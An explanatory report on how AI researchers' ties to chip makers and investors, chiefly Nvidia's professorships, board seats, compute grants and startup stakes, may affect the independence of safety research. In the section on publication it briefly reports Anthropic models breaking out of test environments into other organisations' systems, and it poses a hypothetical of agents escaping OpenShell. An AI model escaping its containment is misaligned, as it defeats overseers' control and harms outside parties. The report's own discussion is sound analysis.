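# Corporate ties of AI researchers to chip makers and investors, and the independence of AI safety research

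## Who is tied to whom, and what a tie could change

Many academics who study artificial intelligence (AI) also have ties to the companies that profit from it. Some hold a dual appointment, meaning a university post and a company post at the same time. Others run their experiments on processors that a company gave them, or own shares in a startup. Some of these academics do safety research, which studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to measure and reduce that risk. Governments and the public rely on this research when they decide how far to trust the companies, so it matters whether the ties change the research.

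People in medicine have argued about the same problem for decades, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. The problem is more complicated in AI because the companies under study also supply much of the equipment researchers need to study them.

### The parties

A chip maker designs or sells the processors that AI runs on. Nvidia is the largest. Its chips provide most of the world's AI compute (the processor time used to train, run and test AI systems), according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's growth. AMD and Huawei sell rival chips, and Google and Amazon design their own.

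Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle buy chips in bulk and rent them out by the hour. These four and Meta, which buys on the same scale mostly for its own use, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

AI labs build the most capable models. The best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent the year before.

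These categories overlap. Google designs chips, rents them to Anthropic and builds competing models in its own lab, Google DeepMind. The AI lab xAI has agreed to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic, a direct rival. Investors own parts of the labs and of smaller AI startups. An investor can also be a supplier, as when a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in a startup that buys its products.

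Universities train AI researchers and employ many of them. The Computing Community Consortium's *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) noted a marked rise in AI professors holding extended joint appointments with companies, and warned that these could change research topics for better or for worse.

Outside evaluators test an AI lab's models or safety practices. Many are small nonprofits, such as METR, and they work on terms the lab has agreed to. Anthropic has given six METR researchers access much like an employee's and has waived its right to block what they publish, apart from narrow categories such as customer data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Accenture, a consulting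 firm, also evaluates Anthropic from the inside, but its financial ties to the lab are more of a concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already ran a joint business group with it.

### Why researchers depend on whoever supplies compute

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to fit large amounts of text or images, and larger models need more processor time. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train notable AI models has doubled roughly every five months. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and Epoch AI found none from a university. In a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (graphics processing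 units, the chips Nvidia sells) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

Public money pays for some of the compute that academics need to work at anything like that scale. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. For the rest, academics must take a company job, work on a joint project with company staff, or get a compute grant, which is a gift of processor time, usually on the giver's own products.

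How much this dependence constrains research is less clear than the gap in hardware suggests. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more compute tended to have more citations, but the study found no strong correlation between compute and whether researchers worked in a university or a company. This is a reason not to assume that every academic lacks compute or that every company researcher has plenty. However, a review of published papers cannot count the projects that researchers never started because they lacked processors.

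For safety research, the more serious problem is checking companies' claims. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that groups without industrial-scale compute can study small models or efficient methods, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its most advanced systems. On this argument, it matters whether universities can test such claims without depending on the firms they are evaluating. A defender of the ties could agree, but reply that if only companies have the equipment, a study done with a company's help may be the only study there is, and should be compared with having no study at all.

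### What a conflict of interest is

Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives the standard definition of a conflict of interest. It is a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). A primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is usually money.

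In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine changed the definition of a conflict of interest. Under the new definition, given in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the committee's report, circumstances need only create a *risk* of undue influence. A conflict therefore exists whether or not the person is actually influenced. Because it comes from the person's position, proving a conflict doesn't prove that their work is biased. A professor who receives a salary from a chip maker has a conflict of interest even if their publication record is flawless.

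The committee considered most secondary interests legitimate, and every scientist has some, such as the wish for recognition. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate. The committee also cites social science research suggesting that even small gifts can sway decisions, and that people may not notice the influence.

The committee argues that most people affected by a professional decision cannot judge whether it was right, and that those who can may find out only after the damage is done. This is its answer to researchers, who often object that others should judge their results and leave their finances alone. In medicine, a rival hospital can at least repeat a trial, but very few people can check a finding about a private model that outsiders cannot run.

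Dual appointments raise a separate concern about time, which the committee calls a conflict of commitment. A professor who spends four days a week at a company may neglect her students even if every paper she writes is sound.

### Four things a tie could change

A tie could change which questions researchers study, what they find, what gets published, and what researchers and companies claim in public. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. Few of the mechanisms it describes require anyone to cheat. Its cases come mostly from social media companies, with AI as a newer instance of the same pattern.

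A company can change which questions a field studies, while leaving every scientist free, by funding those whose topics suit it. It can also fund good research into other causes of the harm its product does, as Coca-Cola did with work on obesity and lack of exercise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies have done something similar by supporting research on how users behave over research on how the platforms work. An AI lab would be doing the same if it funded studies of how criminals misuse chatbots but none of how its own training methods produce deceptive models.

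Compute grants could subtly influence which AI models scientists use. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, examined 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models. They found that papers acknowledging cloud credits from companies made less use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while papers acknowledging donated hardware or supercomputer time made more use of them. The study shows only an association, and scientists who already preferred closed models may have been more likely to apply for credits.

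The design of a study can change its results. The 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues gives an example involving statistical significance, the test of whether a finding could easily be chance. An early Meta study of benefits to users' well-being accepted results with a probability below 0.1. A later collaboration between Meta and academics looked for harm to the 2020 US election and applied a stricter correction because it was testing many effects at once. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The raw probability was 0.015, but the corrected figure was 0.076, so the researchers did not count the result as significant, though it would have passed the earlier study's threshold. The example shows that the choice of threshold can decide whether a result counts as significant, but it is poor evidence that anyone chose the threshold for the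 answer it gave. Correcting for many tests is ordinary good practice, and different teams wrote the two papers.

A company's most direct power over its scientists' research is over publication. They generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval before their work appears. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they alleged showed the company suppressing research on risks to children; Meta replied that any deletions protected minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they know of no paper in which Facebook reports a failed measure against hate speech, and they suspect that such failures exist. They may well be right, but an outsider cannot tell. AI labs do sometimes publish embarrassing news. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic has disclosed that its models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Outsiders don't know what share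 of the labs' bad news such disclosures represent.

Public claims are the hardest of the four to trace, partly because audiences seldom learn who pays the speaker. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people on Meta's list of funded researchers and fellows, but only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. The comparison is rough, since people and papers are different units and some of those people may have published nothing relevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute the lack of disclosure to lax custom and do not suggest that anyone deliberately concealed funding.

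Control of data can affect all four outcomes. Social media companies once gave academics broad access to their data and then withdrew most of it. X at one point told some researchers to delete what they had or pay $42,000 a month. Academics in a data-sharing scheme with Meta waited almost two years for data, which then lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. No one has shown that Meta did this on purpose, but the researchers had no independent way to check the data, and several papers had appeared before the gap was found. Scientists who study a closed AI model are in a similar position, because they can send it questions but cannot download it, inspect it or be sure of running the same version again.

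Even so, Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose a complete separation between companies and universities because, they say, collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and carries their ideas into real products. They argue from selected cases, which show that these things can happen, and in some instances did, but not how often.

### Influence and selection

Suppose a professor joins a chip maker part-time, and most of her later papers use methods that need a great deal of compute. The job may have changed her research, or the chip maker may have hired her because she had favoured such methods for years. The first explanation is influence, in which the tie changes the researcher, and the second is selection, in which the company picks a researcher who already agrees with it or works in a way that suits it.

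Real data have the same ambiguity. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of 295 social media papers in leading journals had recent industry ties that the journals' rules would require authors to disclose. Industry-tied work was unusually common in research on why people share false news, and rare in research on how platforms behave. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the ties shifted scientists' priorities or the companies supported scientists whose priorities already suited them.

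To tell the two accounts apart, one needs to know what the professor did before she took the job, and what similar professors who never took one did. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) gives an example of this kind of comparison. It pairs academics who moved to industry with academics who stayed, matching them on field, gender, yearly output, citations and length of record. It assigns each academic who stayed an artificial moving date, so that both members of the pair have a "before" and an "after". It then compares the change in the movers' citations with the change in the stayers'.

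The same method would work for research topics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of our professor's papers used compute-intensive methods before the appointment and 80% after it, while the average across her field is 30%. Her share after the appointment is 50 percentage points above the field's average and 20 points above her own earlier share. If the share for matched colleagues who didn't take such an appointment rose from 58% to 74% over the same years, because everyone in that specialty was using more compute, the part of her increase that could be due to the appointment is (80 − 60) − (74 − 58) = 4 points.

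Even those 4 points may not be an effect of the job. The professor may have taken it because she was already about to change direction, and matching on past citations would not reveal that. The method can also miss real influence. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) observes that researchers may move towards topics that improve their chances of a company job. Because that shift happens before any tie begins, a before-and-after comparison would count it as selection. A lottery would give better evidence of a tie's effect. If a chip maker had twice as many good applicants for compute grants as it could fund and drew the winners at random, later differences between winners and losers would be due to either the grant or chance.

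If companies give processors, data and salaries mainly to scientists who already hold one view, those scientists will publish more and rise faster, and the literature will tilt towards that view without anyone changing their mind. People sometimes defend the ties by saying that companies select scientists who already agree with them, but that may at most clear the individual professor, whose views are her own.

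### Interests that point in different directions

All of this depends on knowing what the sponsor wants, which was easy in tobacco research. The parties in AI want different things, and some would gain if the public took the dangers *more* seriously. The table lists incentives inferred from what each party sells or owns. It does not show that anyone has acted on them.

| Party | How it makes money | Safety policy that could suit it |
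|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sells more compute | No limits on the size of training runs; safety tests that themselves need a lot of compute |
| Investor in closed models | Owns part of an AI lab that keeps its models private | Strict rules, if smaller rivals and open models cannot afford to meet them |
| Investor in open models | Owns part of a startup that lets anyone download its models | Loose rules, above all on releasing models |
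| Donor to safety research who holds shares in an AI lab | Gains if the lab grows | Rules that this lab can meet more easily than its competitors |

In practice, interests are less clear-cut than the table's entries. Strict rules cost closed labs money too, and their investors might prefer no rules. A donor may give away the shares or care more about the cause than the return. A company like Google, which sells compute and builds models, has interests that fall in more than one row.

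Readers can predict very little about what a paper on AI safety will conclude from industry funding alone. A report that finds a new model dangerous might please an investor in closed models and dismay an investor in open ones. Sponsored studies show a funding effect if they favour the sponsor more often than other studies of the same question do. Anyone testing for this effect has to say which answer the sponsor would have liked before looking at the results.

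## Professors and universities with ties to chip makers

Testing whether ties to chip makers change research requires knowing who has them. Nvidia employs professors who keep their university posts, names academic fellows and gives universities compute. A former provost of Stanford University sat on its board until January 2026.

Most of these professors work on robotics, computer vision or hardware. Few do safety research, so their careers mainly show how such arrangements work. In October 2026, Nvidia announced a gift more directly relevant to safety research, promising $250 million worth of compute to safety and security researchers in the United Kingdom.

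### Professors who also work for Nvidia

Sanja Fidler, an associate professor at the University of Toronto, joined Nvidia in 2018 at the invitation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. She was the first employee of the company's AI lab in Toronto, which grew to just over 80 people under her. She left in 2026 as a vice-president of AI research and did not say what she would do next, according to BetaKit's *U of T prof Sanja Fidler leaves as Nvidia's VP*.

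Dieter Fox has been a professor at the University of Washington since 2000, and he also briefly ran an Intel research lab in Seattle. In 2017, after meeting Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang at a computer vision conference, he opened a robotics lab for the company near the university. He left Nvidia in 2025 to build a robotics team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and kept his professorship, GeekWire reports. Ai2 told GeekWire that the new team would share its simulation environments, benchmarks and datasets openly.

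Yuke Zhu is an associate professor of computer science at UT Austin, according to the university's page *Yuke Zhu*. He directs a robotics lab there and also co-leads a group at Nvidia Research that builds general-purpose models for robots, according to an award citation in the *RAS 2025 ICRA Brochure* (2025) from IEEE RAS, a professional society for robotics engineers. His Nvidia page, also titled *Yuke Zhu*, lists one of the group's models, GR00T N1 for humanoid robots, among his publications.

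Banghua Zhu became an assistant professor at Washington in September 2024 and joined Nvidia the following year, at the same time as the AI researcher Jiantao Jiao. Zhu works on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open AI models. His subjects there include evaluation and AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running code or using other software), so his work is closer to safety research than the roboticists' is. Jiang quotes Zhu's promise of "a strong emphasis on collaboration with developers and academia" in *Nvidia taps 2 young Chinese AI experts to strengthen research*.

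Professors can also gain ties to chip makers by selling them companies. In 2024 Nvidia bought OctoAI, a Seattle startup co-founded by Luis Ceze, another University of Washington computer scientist.

BetaKit and GeekWire report job titles and dates for Fidler and Fox, but not their pay, their hours or the terms their universities agreed to. It is hard to see how anyone could build a company lab of 80 people while doing a full professor's job. Fidler may have taken leave or reduced her university duties, which would make the conflict of commitment smaller than it appears from her two titles.

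These posts could also affect which projects a professor takes on, even if nobody at the company tells the professor what to study. Training a model for humanoid robots takes engineers, robots and a great deal of compute, and few university departments can pay for all three. If the professor's company lab can pay for them, the ambitious work will tend to happen there, and good students will want to be near it.

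Defenders of dual appointments can reply that without them, professors would often leave the university altogether. Fidler co-founded the Vector Institute, a research organisation in Toronto, which she has described as an attempt to slow Canada's brain drain. Fox's career shows that a professor can spend eight years at a chip maker and then take what he learned to a nonprofit that publishes its tools.

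### A seat on the board

Persis Drell, a professor of engineering at Stanford, was a director of Nvidia for more than ten years, including her entire term as the university's provost, or chief academic officer, from 2017 to 2023. She resigned from the board on 20 January 2026 for a new professional opportunity and had no disagreement with the company, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator.

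When Drell left Nvidia's board, she owned about 143,000 shares of the company, worth roughly $26 million, according to TechCentral.ie's *Stanford professor Persis Drell steps down from Nvidia's board of directors* (2026). Nvidia had paid her around $344,000 for the previous year's board work, about three-quarters of it in stock. She also sold around 40,000 shares that year.

Nvidia's share price rose by more than 22,000% between the end of 2015 and Drell's resignation, enough to turn $10,000 of stock into more than $2.2 million. A financial interest that looked trivial when a university first reviewed it could therefore become very large without any new payment or decision. A university that requires professors to declare a tie only when it begins would miss this growth.

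A professor's shares might affect her own papers, while a provost has a say in budgets and appointments across the university, including in departments that buy Nvidia's chips or study how people use them. Neither the filing nor TechCentral.ie describes any university decision that Drell's shares affected, but she still had a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition.

These figures are public because US law requires listed companies to publish what their directors earn and own. The law doesn't cover most employees, so there are no comparable figures for Fidler, Fox or either Zhu. Drell's tie looks larger than theirs partly because only her holdings are public.

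### Fellowships

Nvidia's ties to other academics are looser. Its *Academic Collaborations* lists eight Research Faculty Fellows for 2026. The one-year fellowship honours professors who already work closely with the company's researchers and invites them into a closer partnership. Nvidia does not specify a sum of money for it.

The fellows study subjects closely related to the company's business, including chip design, graphics processor programming, efficient machine learning and electronics cooling. Ken Goodson, a vice provost at Stanford, is one of the two fellows who study heat transfer. The fellow whose work is closest to safety research is Luisa Verdoliva of the University of Naples Federico II, who works on detecting deepfakes.

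This looks like a clear case of selection, since Nvidia honours people whose work it already finds useful. Influence could come later, if a fellow hopes the partnership will continue or a younger colleague notices which subjects attract fellowships. The same page lists partner centres at Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, including Berkeley's main AI research lab, so some researchers have an institutional link to Nvidia that they never sought.

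### Gifts of compute

Between July and October 2026 Nvidia announced three much larger commitments.

| Commitment | Announced | Size | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory with KAIST, a public research university in South Korea | 23 July 2026 | $300 million, including $50 million of compute a year for five years | Researchers at the new laboratory in Seoul |
| US science pledge | 8 October 2026 | $1 billion over five years | Universities, quantum computing, and cloud companies that serve the US government |
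| UK safety and security grant | 14 October 2026 | $250 million of compute over five years | UK safety and security researchers, including two new public AI labs and Imperial College London |

The KAIST agreement ties a university most closely to Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) announced plans to fund at least ten KAIST researchers a year, offer each an internship and hire some Korean researchers full-time. The agreement also provides for joint appointments. One of the lab's priorities is to develop Korean-language models using Nemotron.

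A young researcher at a joint Nvidia–KAIST laboratory could receive a stipend, an internship and a first job from Nvidia. That is a good reason to choose a topic that interests the company, even if the lab's head leaves everyone free to choose. But people who read the lab's papers will know who paid for the work, which they often can't tell from the papers of a professor with a part-time job.

The US pledge is larger and vaguer. Nvidia (2026) lists the three groups that will benefit but not how much each will get, so universities could receive most of the billion dollars or very little. On the day of the pledge, the US Department of Energy announced $159 million of its own for 12 projects in the same government science programme, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Commits $1B To US Science*. The two sums cover different things and periods, but they give some idea of how much a single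 supplier can offer compared with a public funder.

### The UK safety grant

The UK grant will provide $50 million of compute a year for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider community of UK safety and security researchers, according to Nvidia's press release. An unspecified share will support Imperial College London and two publicly funded labs, the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), based at Oxford, and the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), based at University College London.

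Nvidia will pay for researchers to use machines in the UK that belong to its "Cloud Partners", companies that rent out Nvidia hardware. It won't give the researchers chips or cash. Nvidia has yet to agree on the suppliers and commercial terms. Nscale and CoreWeave are plausible candidates, since Nvidia named both as partners in an earlier plan to build UK data centres, but nobody has confirmed either.

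The press release doesn't identify who will decide which researchers get the compute, and that matters more than the total amount. If an independent panel chooses, the grant will work much like public funding with a private donor, but if Nvidia chooses, it can favour projects that suit it and never need to interfere with them afterwards. The release also doesn't mention conditions on recipients or their right to publish. There may be no conditions, but applicants and readers can't yet check.

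Publication rights could matter soon, because Nvidia expects some of the research to use two of its products: OpenShell, open software for running AI agents securely, and Sentry, a reference design. Suppose a doctoral student used the donated compute to show that agents can often escape from OpenShell. Other users would need to know at once, but Nvidia might prefer to fix the fault before discussing it. A short delay for repairs is normal in security research, but a right to block the paper would go further. Without written terms, the student could not know which she had accepted.

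Early coverage includes little independent comment. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* quotes Huang and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who both praise the grant. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), in Imperial's student newspaper, reports that the college had not said which projects or departments would benefit.

The sum is large by the standards of the field. In May 2024 the UK government announced up to £8.5 million in grants for AI safety research (Computer Weekly, *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*), and a single year of Nvidia's compute is worth several times that. This comparison somewhat overstates Nvidia's relative contribution, because the government also funds its own AI Security Institute, and researchers can spend cash on salaries but can use donated compute only for computing.

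BOLD and SOFAIR have a particular reason to be careful about ties to chip makers, because their goals may conflict with Nvidia's commercial interests. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, launched them in June 2026 with up to £60 million between them. Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, puts BOLD's share at £30 million. SOFAIR is to develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and BOLD is to find ways for AI to learn without vast centralised computing power. UKRI hopes that this will make the country less reliant on large technology providers. Nvidia is one of these providers, and its best customers buy its chips for centralised computing.

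The gift won't necessarily turn either lab away from its purpose. To show that a new method needs less compute, a researcher usually has to run the old one as well, which takes a lot of compute. Nvidia might not mind if BOLD succeeds, since cheaper AI could lead people to use more of it. An Nvidia vice-president has publicly praised the lab's search for more efficient methods, in the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*.

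BOLD had several other backers before the October announcement. Nvidia had already given BOLD's research groups grants, compute and engineering help. AMD has signed a memorandum with the lab and also plans to supply compute. Two other companies pay for doctoral posts. A lab with two competing chip suppliers can more easily risk displeasing one of them, provided its code runs on both companies' chips. BOLD has promised to publish its software and work openly, which should make it harder for any sponsor to suppress a result. That promise doesn't bind the other UK researchers, who will get most of the compute.

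### Work that might not happen otherwise

The strongest argument for the UK grant is that some safety experiments need more compute than universities have. If an AI agent does something dangerous once in every 500 attempts at a task, a researcher who can run only 50 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.095). For a 95% chance she needs roughly 1,500 attempts, and she must repeat them for every model, task and safeguard she wants to compare.

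Nvidia hasn't published how many chips the grant will pay for. Assuming a GPU costs $2.50 an hour, $50 million would buy 20 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 2,300 GPUs nonstop for a year. That is a tiny fraction of OpenAI's supply but hundreds of times what a typical academic can use at once, and it could let academics routinely run many experiments that are impossible for them now.

People who have been short of compute speak strongly about getting it. The University of Bristol's Isambard supercomputer contains about 5,000 Nvidia chips, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week*. In Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, the head of Cosine, a startup that trains a coding model on Isambard, says that access "enables the project, full stop". He is a grateful user quoted on Nvidia's own blog, and his company doesn't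 do safety research, but a safety researcher with only a handful of GPUs would probably feel the same.

A chip maker's compute might also make academics more independent of the AI labs. A researcher who relies on OpenAI or Anthropic for processor time has a reason to judge their models leniently. Nvidia earns most of its money from hardware, so it has a less direct interest in whether a particular lab's model looks safe. This argument is weaker for research on open models, one of the grant's themes, because Nvidia publishes open models itself and would benefit from evidence that developers can secure them.

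### A gift that also builds a market

In *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, Lilly (2026) makes the main objection to gifts in kind. He argues that by placing its hardware in universities and national laboratories, Nvidia ensures that the next generation of scientists will build mostly on its products. His argument about the US pledge applies equally to the UK grant and to KAIST.

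Software is a major reason researchers stay with one chip supplier. Nvidia's *The AI Makers* describes chemists at Cambridge using cuEquivariance, an Nvidia software library, to train models of how atoms interact. Such libraries save months of work, but they are generally written for Nvidia's own chips. A group that later wanted to use AMD's chips would have to replace that part of its code and check that the results still held. Its students would also have learned Nvidia's tools and would probably ask for them in their next jobs.

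The money also passes through Nvidia's customers. The UK and KAIST programmes both rent time from cloud companies that use Nvidia hardware, and the US pledge includes direct support for cloud companies. These companies gain a reliable customer and perhaps a reason to buy more chips. How much of the gift returns to Nvidia depends on commercial terms that are not public.

Public funding doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because public computers often contain the same chips. Nvidia (2025) announced that its technology would run seven new systems at two US national laboratories, one with 100,000 Nvidia processors. A scientist who turned down a compute grant on principle and applied for time on one of these machines instead would still write code for Nvidia hardware.

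The objection is good when applied to tools but weaker when applied to findings. A company that wants customers has no obvious reason to care whether a safety paper concludes that agents are dangerous, so long as the experiments ran on its chips, but it does have a reason to prefer safety research that uses a lot of compute. Research on whether governments should limit the size of training runs needs very little compute, and some of its possible conclusions would reduce Nvidia's sales. It would also fall outside the UK grant's stated purpose. A compute grant can reasonably leave out research that doesn't need compute, but if $50 million a year makes one kind of safety research much easier, ambitious young researchers will drift towards it.

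Hopes of renewal could add to this. By the fourth year, a group may have built its experiments and several doctoral projects around donated compute that is due to run out in the fifth. Its leader would have reason to avoid offending Nvidia even if the company never hinted at a condition. A public funder can cause the same anxiety. UKRI gave BOLD and SOFAIR about £8 million each at first and made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. Unlike Nvidia, though, UKRI doesn't sell anything that the labs might criticise.

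The announcements, news reports and one legal filing cited here show that the ties exist and that some are very large. They can't be used to estimate what share of AI professors have such ties, because companies publicise their gifts and famous hires and nobody has to publish the rest. They also provide little evidence of the ties' effects, even for a career as well documented as Fox's. His lab at Nvidia trained robots in simulation, and his team at Ai2 began by building simulation environments, but Nvidia may have given him that interest or hired him because he already had it.

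## Chip makers and investors with stakes in AI startups

Nvidia's gifts to universities are small compared with the stakes it buys in other companies. On 25 October 2026 it held $44.2 billion of publicly traded shares and $65.5 billion of other investments, mainly in private companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). It spent $58 billion on stakes in the first nine months of its financial year, up from $5 billion in the same period a year earlier, according to Mint's *Will Nvidia cut AI startup funding after Jensen Huang’s exit?* (2026).

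Some of these companies build AI models and also do much of the research on how safe those models are.

### How supplier investment works

A chip maker that invests in a startup it supplies becomes one of the startup's owners. In a hypothetical example, a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI startup, and the startup spends all of it on the maker's chips. If the maker's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of production, is 70%, the chips cost $3 billion to make and the maker earns $7 billion of gross profit.

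The chip maker has recovered the $10 billion it paid for its shares in the startup. It still owns the shares, at a net cost of $3 billion before overheads and tax. If the startup fails, the maker loses that $3 billion, whereas an ordinary investor would have lost $10 billion. The example's margin is realistic, since Nvidia's was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026.

The example overstates the benefit to the chip maker in two ways. Only part of the money returns to the chip maker, because startups also pay salaries and usually rent chips from a cloud company. The example also assumes that nobody else would have bought the chips. In NVIDIA (2025), a quarterly results statement, chief executive Jensen Huang described his company's cloud chips as "sold out". A maker in that position could have sold the same chips to another customer for $10 billion, so the stake costs it $10 billion. The stake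 costs less than that only if demand is weak or the startup would otherwise have bought from a rival.

A chip maker that invests in an AI startup also has an interest in how much compute the startup uses, because it profits from selling chips whether or not its shares ever pay off. A venture fund wants the startup to become valuable and may not care how much compute it uses. If a lab cancelled a training run because of a worrying safety result, the chip maker could lose an order as well as some of the value of its shares.

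Startups also depend on Nvidia more than Nvidia depends on any one of them. Nvidia bought $16 billion of equity in the quarter to October 2026 and had revenue of $115.8 billion. If the many companies that received this money had spent all of it on Nvidia's chips that quarter, their combined orders would have made up about 14% of its revenue. Losing one startup would do Nvidia little harm, but a startup that has built its plans around Nvidia's money and chips may not survive losing Nvidia.

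### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Its only goal is a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. 余 (2026) recalls in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that Sutskever promised to work directly towards this goal, without interim products or short-term commercial pressure. Because SSI exists only for safety and sells nothing, it is a good test of what effect a chip maker's money might have.

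On 27 July, SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced a long-term partnership and an investment by Nvidia in SSI. SSI also gets access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of hardware. It expects to have ten times as much compute within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement.

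Nvidia gets SSI's help in developing its current and future hardware, and it wins a customer from a competitor. SSI had relied mainly on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

The companies also disclosed that Nvidia entered the partnership "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Nvidia has therefore seen safety research that independent safety researchers cannot check. Outsiders know very little about it. Sutskever has said that it concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, and according to the announcement, the aim is a "robustly aligned" AI, meaning one that reliably does what its makers intend.

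Neither Nvidia nor SSI disclosed how much Nvidia paid. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) gives $5 billion, citing Reuters, and Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* gives the same figure, citing Bloomberg. Investors had valued SSI at $32 billion in April 2025. If Nvidia bought $5 billion of new shares at that valuation, it would own about 13.5% of the company (5 ÷ 37), but the actual price is not public.

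The announcement leaves out the terms that matter most for independence. It doesn't mention a seat on SSI's board or whether Nvidia will continue to see the research. It also doesn't specify how much of the money SSI must spend on Nvidia's hardware, whether SSI may keep using Google's, or whether Nvidia could delay or block a publication.

The order of events suggests that Nvidia chose SSI for the research it already planned at least as much as Nvidia influenced that research. Sutskever had argued that making existing models bigger was yielding diminishing gains, and he wanted a different approach. Nvidia looked at that approach before it invested, and by then SSI wanted a great deal of compute to pursue it. A lab with an equally good safety idea that needed only a few dozen chips would have had much less to offer a chip maker.

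The deal may also have protected SSI's original purpose. SSI has no product and depends on its investors' money, so $5 billion could keep it from having to sell a chatbot for years. Before the deal with Nvidia, SSI already depended on Google for chips, and Google runs a large AI lab of its own. Nvidia mainly sells hardware, so it has less reason than Google to want SSI to fail.

### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI

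In 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a partnership to install enough Nvidia systems to draw at least 10 gigawatts of electricity. Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. According to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, the Financial Times reported in April 2026 that the companies had cut this deal substantially. By then, OpenAI had announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia.

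In August 2026 Nvidia added a guarantee of up to $105 billion for data centres that OpenAI will rent in Ohio. Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, sets out the terms. OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank already part-own the landlord, SB Energy, and Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in it. If OpenAI stops paying, SB Energy can find another tenant or sell, and Nvidia makes up any shortfall against a guaranteed minimum value. OpenAI then owes Nvidia that money. With invented figures, if the guaranteed value of one lease were $20 billion and a sale raised $14 billion, Nvidia would pay $6 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, stresses that Nvidia is backing the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent.

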